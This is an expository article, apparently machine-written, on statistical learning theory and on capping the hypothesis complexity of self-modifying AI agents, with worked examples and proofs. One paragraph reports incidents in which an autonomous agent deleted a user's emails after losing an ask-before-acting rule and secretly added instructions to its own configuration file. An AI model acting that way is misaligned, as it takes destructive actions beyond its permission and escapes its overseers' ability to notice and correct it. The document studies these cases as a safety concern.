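# Limiting hypothesis complexity as a safety constraint on open-ended learners

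## What it means to limit what a learner can express

In machine learning, limiting hypothesis complexity means restricting in advance the range of rules that a learning system can adopt. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, which studies when a system trained on a sample will also do well on cases outside it, and goes back to work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. In the classical setting, a human designer fixes the range of rules and the system chooses from it. Some AI systems now rewrite their own code, tools or memory, which can widen that range. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proposed capping that growth as a guardrail. Such a cap might keep a system's test results trustworthy, and it might keep the system's conduct safe, but support for one claim is not automatically support for the other.

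### Rules, classes and errors

A hypothesis is a function the learner might adopt to give an answer for every possible input. The hypothesis class is the set of all such functions the learner can express in its present form. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define the true risk of a hypothesis as the probability that it answers wrongly on a new case drawn at random. Its empirical risk is the share of wrong answers on a given sample. The learner never sees the process that generates the cases, so it can't compute the true risk and has to use the empirical risk, which it can compute, as a stand-in.

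The learner picks its rule using a sample called the training set. The designer holds back a separate sample, the validation set, to compare rules after training. The standard theory assumes that all cases, old and new, come independently from the same source. If the source changes, low error on old cases may not predict low error on new ones.

A learner overfits when it picks a rule that does well on the training set and much worse elsewhere. The textbook's extreme case is a memorizing rule, which repeats the recorded answer for every training case and answers "no" to everything else. Its empirical risk is zero for any sample, even though it has learned nothing about cases outside that sample.

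In a simple example, each input is a number x on a line. The learner computes a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + … + w_d x^d, whose degree d is the highest power of x, and answers "yes" where the value is positive and "no" elsewhere. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, so it divides the line into at most d + 1 alternating stretches of "yes" and "no".

Capacity means how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary data. The standard measure for yes/no rules is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree at most d, it is d + 1, because such a polynomial can cross zero at most d times. The hardest labels to match on d + 1 points alternate at every point, and they need only d crossings. With one more point, alternating labels need d + 1 crossings, which exceeds the limit. The VC dimension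 is therefore 4 for degree 3, 16 for degree 15, and infinite for the class of all polynomials.

### Too poor and too rich

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "no" in the first quarter, "yes" in the second, "no" in the third and "yes" in the fourth. Noise flips one label in ten, so even the correct rule has a true risk of 10%. The learner receives 20 evenly spaced points. Noise has flipped two of their labels, one in the middle of the second quarter and one in the middle of the third.

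With degree 1, the learner can use only one crossing. Wherever it puts the crossing, it gets at least a quarter of the line wrong, and its true risk is at least 30%. More data would not bring the risk below 30%, because the class contains no better hypothesis.

A degree-3 polynomial can cross at most three times, which is the number of crossings the correct rule needs. The best fit misclassifies the two flipped points and gets the other 18 right, so its empirical risk is 10%. If the learner places each crossing midway between neighbouring points, its true risk is also 10%.

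A polynomial of degree 15 fits the sample better but is wrong on more of the line. The 20 labels change from one point to the next only seven times, so a polynomial with up to fifteen crossings can match them all, including the flipped ones, and its empirical risk is zero. But each flipped point now sits in an interval, about a twentieth of the line wide, where the polynomial is wrong, and the true risk is 18%. Another polynomial of the same degree could use the eight spare crossings to add four more wrong intervals in the gaps between sample points. Its empirical risk would still be zero, but its true risk would be about 34%.

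There are 1,048,576 ways to label twenty points "yes" or "no". Rules of degree 3 can produce 2,320 of them, and rules of degree 15 can produce all but 2,320. If coin tosses decided the labels, some degree-15 rule would almost certainly match them all, while some degree-3 rule would do so only about once in 450 tries. A perfect match at degree 15 is therefore hardly evidence of a real pattern in the labels.

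Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard description of this trade-off. The true risk of the chosen rule is the sum of the approximation error, which is the true risk of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much the chosen rule's true risk exceeds that of the best one. Degree 1 has a high approximation error, while degree 15 has a high estimation error. The degree-15 class still contains the good degree-3 rule, since the higher coefficients can be zero, but 20 noisy points are too few to identify it. With many thousands of points, degree 15 would do little harm, so whether a class is too rich always depends on the data available.

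A validation set can reveal overfitting. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit curves of degree 2, 3 and 10 to one small sample. Degree 10 has the lowest training error, but degree 3 has the lowest validation error, so a designer who looks at both will choose degree 3. They warn that someone who tries too many candidates on the same validation set risks overfitting that set too.

### A learner that raises its own degree

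So far a person has chosen the degree. Now let the learner choose it, and let it move up to a higher degree whenever this lowers its error on the 20 training points. (Even degrees bring no gain on these particular points, so it skips them.)

| Degree | Errors on the 20 training points | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | 18% |

Each increase in degree passes the learner's own test, but every increase after degree 3 makes the learner worse. It stops at degree 7 only because it has no errors left to remove. More data would not fix this if the learner kept using the same test. Among 1,000 points with the same noise, neighbouring labels differ about 180 times, so a perfect fit needs a degree of about 180, and with 10,000 points it needs about 1,800. The learner's capacity grows in proportion to the data, so there is never enough data to prevent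 overfitting.

Wang and colleagues use a polynomial learner of the same sort. It can change how it searches its hypothesis class by switching its update method, for instance from one form of gradient descent to another. It can also change the class itself by adding one to its degree whenever its utility, an internal score, goes up. Their analysis depends on the union of all the hypothesis classes that the learner could come to have under its own rule for accepting changes, which may be called the reachable class. The capacity of the reachable class is finite if the degree has a ceiling. Otherwise, it can grow forever, even though each edit looks like an improvement when the learner makes it.

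A capacity cap is an upper limit on the capacity of the reachable class, and Wang and colleagues combine one with a required gain on validation data in what they call a two-gate rule. The difficulty is that real systems do not come with a degree that an overseer can read off. They have several ways of changing themselves:

- **Code.** AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, rewrites the code of a research agent and hands each accepted version to the next round; Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report that it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites in eight days, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps an archive of its own altered versions, works along related lines.
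- **Tools.** Live-SWE-Agent, a software-repair agent covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while it is running.
- **Memory.** Other agents store experience from each interaction and draw on it later, which *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists among the main directions of the field.
- **Retraining.** The same list includes agents that adjust their own parameters, the numbers that training sets, using data they have generated themselves.

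A system can modify itself without expanding the class of rules it can express. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and let it edit them by reasoning, with no training run. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Each edit replaced blocks of numbers with blocks of the same shape, so the model's rule changed but the class of rules the network could express did not. The polynomial learner does the same when it picks new coefficients without changing the degree. New tools and larger memories are more like raising the degree, because they can let the system express rules it could not express before.

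### Open-ended and self-modifying learners

A self-modifying learner can change the parts of itself that determine how it learns and what it can express. Wang and colleagues count five such parts: the update rule, the representation, the architecture, the machine and memory it runs on, and the procedure that selects and approves changes. Even the last need not stay fixed, since *Hyperagents* (2026) presents programs in which the mechanism that generates improvements can itself be modified.

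The boundaries of the term are still loose. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require an agent to make lasting changes to its parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience. An agent that only follows a new instruction for one task does not qualify. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration rather than the current norm, and include systems that still depend on people for part of the loop.

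An open-ended learner is a system that keeps producing new tasks, skills or designs with no fixed end point. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this more precisely using an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, whenever the observer stops updating, some later product will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. It is learnable if a longer record of past products improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon knows all there is to know about static. If the television instead jumps between unrelated channels, its output is not learnable, because the channels already seen don't help the observer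 predict the next one.

Neither property implies the other. Hughes and colleagues give AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, as one example of open-endedness. AdA kept acquiring skills that an observer would not have foreseen, but it did so by training a neural network, without redesigning itself. AIDE², by contrast, changes its own code, but its tasks, budget and grading method are fixed, and its set-up does not require endless novelty.

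A system that is both open-ended and self-modifying is harder to assess than a system with only one of these properties. The theory assumes a fixed source of test cases, which open-endedness removes, and a hypothesis class that stays fixed, which self-modification rules out.

### Three aims of a cap

The most modest aim is to get test results that can be trusted. Sterkenburg calls the relevant guarantee "what-you-see-is-what-you-get", meaning that, with high probability, the empirical risk of every rule in the class is close to its true risk. A low-capacity class gives this guarantee even if all its rules are bad, which is still useful because the training error will then probably show that they are bad. Evidence relevant to this aim comes from theorems about capacity and error, experiments that compare measured error with error on fresh cases, and records of many candidates competing on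 the same benchmark.

A more demanding aim is a learner that people can still correct, by noticing a bad change, stopping it and undoing it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2025) describes two incidents with OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that runs on users' own accounts. In one, the agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when it condensed its memory. It began deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

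A capacity cap would probably not have stopped either change, because a lost sentence or a few added lines can completely change a system's conduct while leaving the range of rules it can express about the same. A cap might still make safety checks easier. Sheth and colleagues point out that a check passed today may not hold for what the system produces later. Limiting the range of possible successors would at least narrow what the check has to cover. Confirming this would take trials in which people or monitoring systems try to detect, halt and reverse changes, as well as tests of whether a learner can alter the cap itself. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only as long as the gate enforcing it stays intact.

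The last aim is to limit what the system can do. AdA gives some support for this aim. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute partly to the size of its network and partly to the limited variety of its tasks. But network size is different from capacity, which measures the variety of rules in a class, not the power of any one rule. A class with a single rule has VC dimension zero, however elaborate or dangerous that rule is. A very able system can therefore satisfy a strict cap on VC dimension. Evidence on this aim has to come from testing the system's ability under different limits on network size, computing power, memory and tools.

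## Proofs for a learner whose hypotheses are fixed in advance

The classical theorems apply when the hypothesis class is fixed before any data arrive. They are relevant to the most modest aim of a complexity cap, which is to give an overseer test results they can trust.

### Shattering

A class of rules shatters a set of points if its rules can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. In one example, each rule draws a straight line across a plane and answers "yes" on one side of it. These rules shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two, but this does not lower the VC dimension, since one shattered set of three is enough. They cannot shatter any set of four points,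 so their VC dimension is 3. If one of the four lies in the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

An overseer cannot always limit a learner's capacity by capping the number of adjustable parameters. For polynomials on a line, the number of parameters and the VC dimension are both one more than the degree. But the standard counterexample, which Sterkenburg gives, is a class in which each rule answers "yes" wherever sin(αx) is positive. This class has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. Suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels "yes", "no" and "yes". With α = 101π, the three sines are those of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, which are positive, negative and positive. A similar choice of α works for any labels on any number of points spaced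 in this way.

### From one rule to a whole class

If a single rule is chosen before the sample is drawn, its error on the sample (empirical risk) estimates its overall error (true risk) much as an opinion poll estimates public opinion. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by more than t on m examples is at most 2e^(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, the chance of a gap above 2 percentage points is less than one in a thousand.

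A learner picks its rule after seeing the sample, because the rule's measured error is low. If a class has a million rules, the measured error of as many as 670 could be off by more than 2 points on a typical sample, and a learner that searches for low measured error is likely to find the ones that look better than they are. Preventing this requires a small gap between measured and true error for all the rules at once. With finitely many rules, one can add up their chances of misleading the learner.

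Adding up fails for an infinite class, but many of its rules agree on the sample, so what counts is the number of different labellings they produce. On 1,000 points, polynomials of degree 3 produce about 332 million labellings, out of a possible total that has 302 digits. In general, if the VC dimension is a finite number K, the number of labellings grows no faster than roughly the Kth power of m, while the chance that any one of them misleads shrinks exponentially with m. Given enough data, the shrinking wins. (The labellings themselves depend on the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one of the same size.)

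This gives uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

|true risk − empirical risk| ≤ c √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the source of the data. For illustration, set c to 1, m to 10,000 and δ to 0.05. The largest gap is then about 0.03 for K = 4 and 0.32 for K = 1,000. For K = 10,000 the bound is above 1, which is no information, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

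The same bound explains why a learner can do well by picking the rule with the least measured error, a method called empirical risk minimization. If the bound, ε, is 3 percentage points and the best rule in the class has a true risk of 10%, that rule's empirical risk is at most 13%. The learner's chosen rule has the lowest empirical risk in the class, so its empirical risk is also at most 13%, and its true risk is at most 16%. In general, the chosen rule's true risk is within 2ε of the best rule's.

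A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner can come within any chosen distance of the best rule, with any chosen probability short of certainty, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on the data source. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory is that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is also necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence and for PAC learning by empirical risk minimization.

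If a class has infinite VC dimension, no learner can guarantee low error, however many examples it sees. For any number of examples m, the class shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose the data source draws from these points equally often, and each point's label is fixed in advance by a coin toss. Some rule in the class labels every point correctly, but the learner sees at most half of the points and can only guess on the rest, so on average it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Increasing m does not help, because the class also shatters a larger set. Hanneke and Moran (2026) state in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that, with the worst data source chosen for each sample size, the best learner's excess error shrinks like 1/√m if the VC dimension is finite and otherwise does not shrink to zero.

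The theorem is of limited use to an overseer in two ways. First, its probabilities apply before the sample is drawn. Sterkenburg points out that it doesn't strictly follow that a particular rule with a low measured error probably has a low true error, and that reaching this conclusion takes a further step of reasoning. Second, a test can be trustworthy without finite capacity. If someone freezes a rule and then tests it on 10,000 fresh cases, its true error exceeds its measured error by at most about 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, however rich the class it came from. Capacity matters when someone uses the same data both to choose a rule and to score it.

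### A price for every bit

Bounds based on VC dimension apply the same penalty to every rule in a class. Another bound applies a larger penalty to rules with a longer description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule in a code fixed in advance. Sutherland (2024) derives this bound in *Nonuniform Learning*.

The first is a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, write 0 or 1 each time, and stop when we complete a codeword, the chance of ending on a given codeword of b bits is 2^(−b). The process can end on only one codeword, so these chances add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality.

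The second is the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, by which a single rule's true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Now allow a total failure probability of δ, and give a rule of b bits the share δ·2^(−b). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the slack. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the code satisfies

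true risk ≤ empirical risk + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Length of the rule | Slack | Examples needed for a slack of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | about 96,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | about 960,000 |

At 10,000 bits the guarantee is worthless, because the error rate it allows is no better than a coin toss. Ten thousand bits is 1,250 characters of plain text, less than a page of computer code. A self-editing agent's program is usually far longer, so the bound would need either a lot of data or a more compact encoding. The encoding could describe only the changes to a starting program, which is legitimate as long as the starting program and the encoding are both fixed before the data exist.

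The order matters because description length depends on the language. Anyone can invent a language in which a favourite rule takes one bit. Sutherland compares this to a website where people compete to write the shortest program for a task. By default, the site bans languages created after the contest began. A learner that can rewrite its own tools would need a similar ban. Otherwise it could add a long rule to its library after seeing the data and then call the rule by a short name, which would make the bit count meaningless.

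For the same reason, a short rule is not inherently more trustworthy than a long one. *Understanding Machine Learning* first presents the bound as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simplicity, but later concedes that a rule's length alone doesn't make it generalize better. The guarantee holds because only a few rules can have short codewords, and someone has to choose which ones before looking at the data.

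### Structural risk minimization

The same rationing works for whole classes. Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, chooses among ever larger classes by minimizing measured error plus a penalty for capacity. In the version that Sutherland sets out, it runs as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, the designer splits a very rich class into a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension. For polynomials, the sequence could be degree 1, degree 2, and so on.
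2. The designer gives each class a positive weight w, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The weight is the class's share of the allowed failure probability. For degree d it could be 2^(−d).
3. The learner takes the classes in order, finds the rule with the least empirical risk in each, and adds the penalty c √((K + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m), where K is the VC dimension of that class.
4. It keeps the rule with the lowest sum so far.
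5. It stops when the penalty alone, for every class still to come, is higher than that sum.

The polynomial learner in the earlier example went past degree 3, the right choice, to degree 7 on 20 noisy points. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty changes which degree it chooses.

| Degree | Empirical risk | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
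| 7 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Degree 3 is now best, and the learner does not need to try degree 5, because the penalty there is already above 0.77. With 1,000 points the choice is no longer close, since the sum is about 0.20 at degree 3 and 0.56 at degree 180, which is roughly the degree the unpenalized learner would have chosen.

With 20 points, the result is partly luck. If c were 1.1 instead of 1, the learner would choose degree 1, which is too simple. Sutherland regards this as the main practical weakness of the method. The bounds have to hold for all data sources, so they are usually too cautious, and a learner that minimizes them favours simple rules too strongly. Its performance then depends on how well its designers can prove tight bounds. In practice, people more often use a validation set to choose between classes.

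With high probability, the chosen rule's error exceeds that of any rule in the sequence by at most the penalty for that rule's class plus a small term for sampling noise. Knowing the right class beforehand would remove only the ln(1/w) inside the square root. For degree 3 and 10,000 points, this would lower the bound by less than half a percentage point.

A penalty also limits complexity, but the limit keeps rising as the learner gets more data. For any given sample, the penalty eventually exceeds any gain from a better fit, so the learner never gets beyond some finite class. In the polynomial example, the highest degree worth trying is 4 with 20 points, about 20 with 1,000 points and just under 100 with 10,000.

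### Learning without a uniform guarantee

The class of all polynomials has an infinite VC dimension, so by the fundamental theorem it has no uniform guarantee. Structural risk minimization still learns it in a weaker sense, which learning theorists call nonuniform learnability. The number of examples needed may depend on the rule the learner is supposed to match, but not on the data source. In the polynomial example, with c = 1, reducing the penalty to 0.05 takes about 3,600 examples if that rule has degree 3 and about 205,000 if it has degree 300.

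Benedek and Itai showed that a class is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, as Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues recount in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). One direction follows from structural risk minimization, which learns any such union. To prove the other, Sutherland takes a learner that succeeds on the class and groups the rules by how many examples it needs to get within 1/8 of each one with probability 6/7. That number is finite for every rule, so every rule falls into a group. The learner handles each whole group with a fixed number of examples, so by the fundamental theorem each group has finite VC dimension.

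This is the most important result in the classical theory for a cap on self-improving systems. A hard ceiling on capacity is necessary for a uniform guarantee, but not for every useful guarantee. The result's condition is also very easy to meet. Every computer program is a finite string of bits, so one can list all the rules that programs can carry out, and each rule on its own is a class of VC dimension zero. In principle, then, even a learner that could adopt any program would have this kind of guarantee, provided that it penalized longer programs. These theorems don't address whether it could find a good program in a reasonable time.

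The penalty matters because, as Sterkenburg proves, empirical risk minimization, which has no penalty, fails to learn any class of infinite VC dimension, even in the nonuniform sense. The proof uses 2m points that the class shatters. A source draws these points equally often and gives each draw the target's label two times out of three and the wrong label otherwise. In a sample of m examples, about 60% of the draws are points that appear only once. The learner has nothing to check those labels against, so it copies the wrong ones along with the right ones. For every large enough m, the learner's true risk has a probability of more than 1/45 of exceeding the target's by at least 1/48.

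With a hard cap, an overseer can calculate before training how many examples the guarantee requires, whereas with a penalty the overseer has to see which class the final rule came from before working out how far to trust its measured error. An overseer who wanted more control could combine the two by rejecting any rule whose penalty was above, say, 0.1, which would amount to a cap that rises in proportion to the data.

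### Rates for a single data source

Uniform guarantees are pessimistic because they allow for a different worst-case source at each sample size. In practice the source stays put while the sample grows. Bousquet and colleagues therefore fix the source first and ask how fast the error then falls, allowing the constants to depend on the source. They call this universal learning. They assume that there is no noise and that the class contains rules with a true risk of zero, or as close to zero as one likes. Apart from trivial classes with one or two rules, there are then only three possibilities for the best achievable rate:

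- **Exponential**, like e^(−n) for n examples. Every finite class belongs here, because each imperfect rule has a fixed chance of being caught out by every new example.
- **Linear**, like 1/n. An example is the class of thresholds on the real line, whose rules answer "yes" to every number from some cut-off upwards.
- **Arbitrarily slow.** The error still goes to zero, but for any schedule, however lenient, there is a source on which the learner keeps falling behind.

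The rate depends on a game in which an adversary presents points and may declare any label that is still consistent with some rule in the class. If the adversary cannot force mistakes forever, the rate is exponential. Otherwise, the rate is linear unless the adversary can present one point, then two, then three, and so on without end, with every labelling of each new batch still possible. In that case, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

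VC dimension does not determine which case applies. Suppose the inputs are split into groups of one, two, three and so on, and each rule answers "yes" only to members of a single group. The VC dimension is infinite because the rules shatter every group. But a single "yes" example identifies the right group and leaves only finitely many rules, so the rate is exponential. A cap on VC dimension would forbid this class even though it is easy to learn.

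Polynomials of all degrees can match any labels on the first n points of an infinite list, for every n, and this is enough to force arbitrarily slow learning rates. This is consistent with the class being nonuniformly learnable, because the slow cases come from sources that no single polynomial fits perfectly, although polynomials of higher and higher degree come ever closer. On such a source, there is no target rule in the class to determine how many examples the learner needs. The learner could keep raising its degree and improving forever, with no way to predict how quickly it would improve.

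Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to noisy data. Finite classes keep the exponential rate. An infinite class has a rate that is just short of exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow, and the same two games determine which.

Specially designed learners achieve these rates. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) studied a learner that picks any rule with the least measured error, again without noise. They found that its guaranteed rate can be exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n or arbitrarily slow, and that the last case occurs exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. So even when the source is fixed, this learner needs a finite VC dimension to avoid arbitrarily slow rates, while a learner with a better way of choosing can sometimes avoid them without one.

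### What justifies a preference for simplicity

In a 2025 paper, Sterkenburg justifies penalizing complexity as a means to an end. Someone who wants assurance that measured errors are close to true ones, and that the learner will find nearly the best rule available, has to use a class of low capacity, because the fundamental theorem implies that no other class provides it. This reason holds whatever the world is like, so it avoids the objection that penalizing complexity only makes sense if the truth is simple. The philosopher John Norton has argued along the lines of that objection that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific background facts about the subject. Simplifying as far as possible would leave a class with one rule and nothing to learn. Since Sterkenburg's argument gives no reason to think that the class contains a good rule, people have to use what they already know about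 the problem to limit how far they simplify.

Simplicity here is a property of the class of rules, not of any single rule in it. Sterkenburg cites Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the bounds for a set of short rules would be the same for any other set with the same number of rules. The argument therefore does not support the idea that a simple-looking rule is more accurate, let alone safer.

In 2026 Sterkenburg extended the argument to structural risk minimization, for cases where nobody knows enough to choose one small class. The objection has more force here, because the guarantee is better when the target happens to be early in the sequence of classes. He answers that the learner gains a lot if the designer's ordering is good and loses little if it is bad. For example, with 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05, the error term is a little over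 half of what it would be without a penalty if the best rule is in the 25th class. If the best rule is only in the last class, the error term is about 2% larger than without a penalty.

That helps little if the bound without a penalty was already useless, so Sterkenburg adds that the designer can usually tell which case has occurred, and therefore whether to carry on or start again. If the chosen rule comes from an early class, its measured error is reliable, whether high or low. A rule from a very late class is a sign that the ordering was wrong. He admits a gap in the argument, since no theorem shows that every method with these guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, might be an exception.

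Sterkenburg is more doubtful about nonuniform learnability. A sample size that depends on the target rule is of little help in planning, because nobody knows the target beforehand. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls PAC learning the only useful definition of learnability in this respect. A still weaker definition requires only that the error eventually reach its minimum, at a speed that may also depend on the source of the data. When the possible inputs form a countable set, even a learner that only memorizes its training data meets this definition. Sterkenburg therefore rests his case on the bounds for a sample of a given size, which an overseer can calculate after training.

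Those bounds are often far too loose to explain why very large networks work so well. They also require someone to fix the list of classes, the weights and the code before the data arrive, whereas a self-modifying learner may choose its next class based on data it has already seen. The proofs can cover such a learner only if the class fixed at the start includes every hypothesis the learner could reach.

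## Proofs for a learner that changes its own hypotheses

Wang and colleagues apply classical learning theory to a self-modifying learner's reachable class, the union of all the hypothesis classes it could come to have. Their central theorem is that a uniform guarantee still holds after self-modification exactly when the reachable class has finite VC dimension.

### The boundary theorem

In this model, the learner computes a utility from its current state and data, and it makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises this utility. A better fit to the data never lowers the utility. The learner picks the rule with the lowest empirical risk in its current class.

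Suppose the reachable class has a finite VC dimension K. This class covers every path the learner could take on any data, so it is fixed before the training sample is drawn. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classical bound ε = c √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m) holds for every reachable rule.

Every class the learner uses is contained in the reachable class, so the same ε holds however many changes it makes. When the learner stops, its rule has the lowest empirical risk in its final class, so its true risk is within 2ε of the lowest true risk in that class.

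If the reachable class has infinite VC dimension, the coin-toss argument for a fixed class applies to it too. However many examples the learner sees, there is some source of data on which its average error is at least a quarter.

Wang and colleagues use the mathematics of the fundamental theorem. Their contribution is the choice of hypothesis class, which they initially got wrong.

### What the revision corrected

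The paper appeared in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, and Wang and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The first version required a ceiling on the VC dimension of each reachable class separately. The revised version requires the much stronger condition that the union of these classes have finite VC dimension.

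For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and each finite set of numbers has its own class containing a single rule, which answers "yes" on that set and "no" elsewhere. One rule can't label even one point both ways, so each class has VC dimension 0. Yet the union of these classes shatters every finite set of inputs. A learner that can switch between classes can therefore memorize its data by moving to the class whose rule answers "yes" on exactly the inputs recorded as "yes", even though every class it uses has VC dimension 0.

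Suppose coin tosses label 20,000 numbers and the learner receives 10,000 random draws from them. Its empirical risk is zero, but it has seen only about 39% of the numbers, so its true risk is about 30%. With K = 0, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound would limit the gap between the two risks to less than 2 percentage points. The first version's proof avoided this problem by assuming that all accepted classes fit inside one reference class of limited capacity, but a limit on each class doesn't guarantee that.

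An overseer who measures low capacity in every new version of a system has therefore not established that the guarantee holds. How much this matters depends on how many versions are possible. If the learner can choose among a million classes listed in advance, each with a VC dimension of at most 100, the union has a VC dimension below 300, because the million classes together can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of 300 points. If the versions are all the programs of up to 10,000 bits, the same counting argument guarantees only that the VC dimension of the union is below about 11,000.

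The revision also weakened the guarantee on the learner's error. The first version compared the learner's final rule with the best rule in the whole capped class. The later version compares it only with the best rule in the learner's last class, because the learner minimized its error only in that class. The learner may therefore miss better rules that the cap allows. If the polynomial learner described earlier stops at degree 1 under a cap that allows degree 3, it is guaranteed only to come close to 30% error, the best possible at degree 1, even though degree 3 could achieve 10%.

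### Changes to the other parts

So far the learner has changed its representation, which directly alters the hypothesis class. Wang and colleagues analyze changes to the architecture, the approval procedure, the machine and the update rule by working out how each change affects that class.

An architecture determines which functions a network can compute, so changing the architecture changes the hypothesis class. The approval procedure determines which classes the learner can reach, and a strict procedure can make an infinite reachable class finite. Moving the learner to another general-purpose computer changes its running time but not the number of examples it needs.

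Moving to a machine with a fixed amount of memory can destroy the guarantee, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Wang and colleagues use the example of thresholds on the whole numbers. A machine with N memory states must end training in one of them, so it can produce at most N different rules. For some thresholds, none of these rules is close enough, and the error stays above a fixed level however much data arrives.

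Changing the update rule does not change the hypothesis class. If the learner still picks the hypothesis with the least empirical risk, the guarantee is unaffected. If the class has infinite VC dimension, no update rule can restore the guarantee. For learners that don't fully minimize empirical risk, Wang and colleagues prove a separate bound based on step mass, M, the sum of the sizes of all training steps.

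The proof compares two training runs that share all their random choices but whose samples differ in one of the m examples. At almost every step both runs use the same example, and the distance between their parameters grows by a factor of at most 1 + βη, where η is the step size and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. With probability 1/m, a step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2Gη to the distance, where G is the largest possible gradient. If a unit of distance changes the loss by at most L, the expected gap between true and empirical risk is at most

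(2LG / m) · M · e^(βM).

With 10,000 examples and L, G and β all equal to 1, the bound is 0.0005 for M = 1 and 0.15 for M = 5, and it exceeds 1 before M reaches 7. The first version had no exponential factor because its proof let the distance grow at only one of every m steps.

Ordinary training goes far beyond this range. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier with 90 passes over about 50,000 images, in batches of 128 and with a step size of 0.1. The step mass is about 3,500, even ignoring their optimizer's momentum, which the bound doesn't cover. The bound also requires the sequence of step sizes and update types to stay the same if one training example is replaced. This excludes a learner that changes its update rule in response to how its training is going, the case that matters most for self-modification.

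The analysis considers changes to one part at a time, but real agents may change several together. Wang and colleagues warn that combining a small architecture change with a new representation can multiply capacity, so separate budgets for each part are not enough. They describe finding a usable measure of capacity for a whole system, including its tools, as an open problem.

### The two-gate rule

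Wang and colleagues propose an approval rule that keeps the learner on the safe side of the boundary. Before looking at the validation data, the designer fixes a reference class with VC dimension at most K, which must contain the learner's starting class, and a margin τ. From K and the number of validation cases, the designer computes the error radius ε, using the same formula as before. The learner may then make a change only if it passes two gates:

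1. The error on the validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new hypothesis class lies inside the reference class.

The 2ε is there because the old rule's measured error may be too high by ε and the new rule's too low by ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every accepted change:

true risk (new) ≤ measured error (new) + ε ≤ measured error (old) − ε − τ ≤ true risk (old) − τ.

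So the true risk falls by at least τ each time. The table shows what this requires with c = 1, δ = 0.05 and τ close to zero. Its last row is for a different procedure, in which someone fixes 1,000 candidates in advance and tests them on fresh data.

| Limit | Error radius with 10,000 cases | Gain a change must show | Cases needed to accept one-point gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 0.03 | 5 points | 280,000 |
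| K = 16 | 0.04 | 9 points | 760,000 |
| K = 100 | 0.10 | 20 points | 4.1 million |
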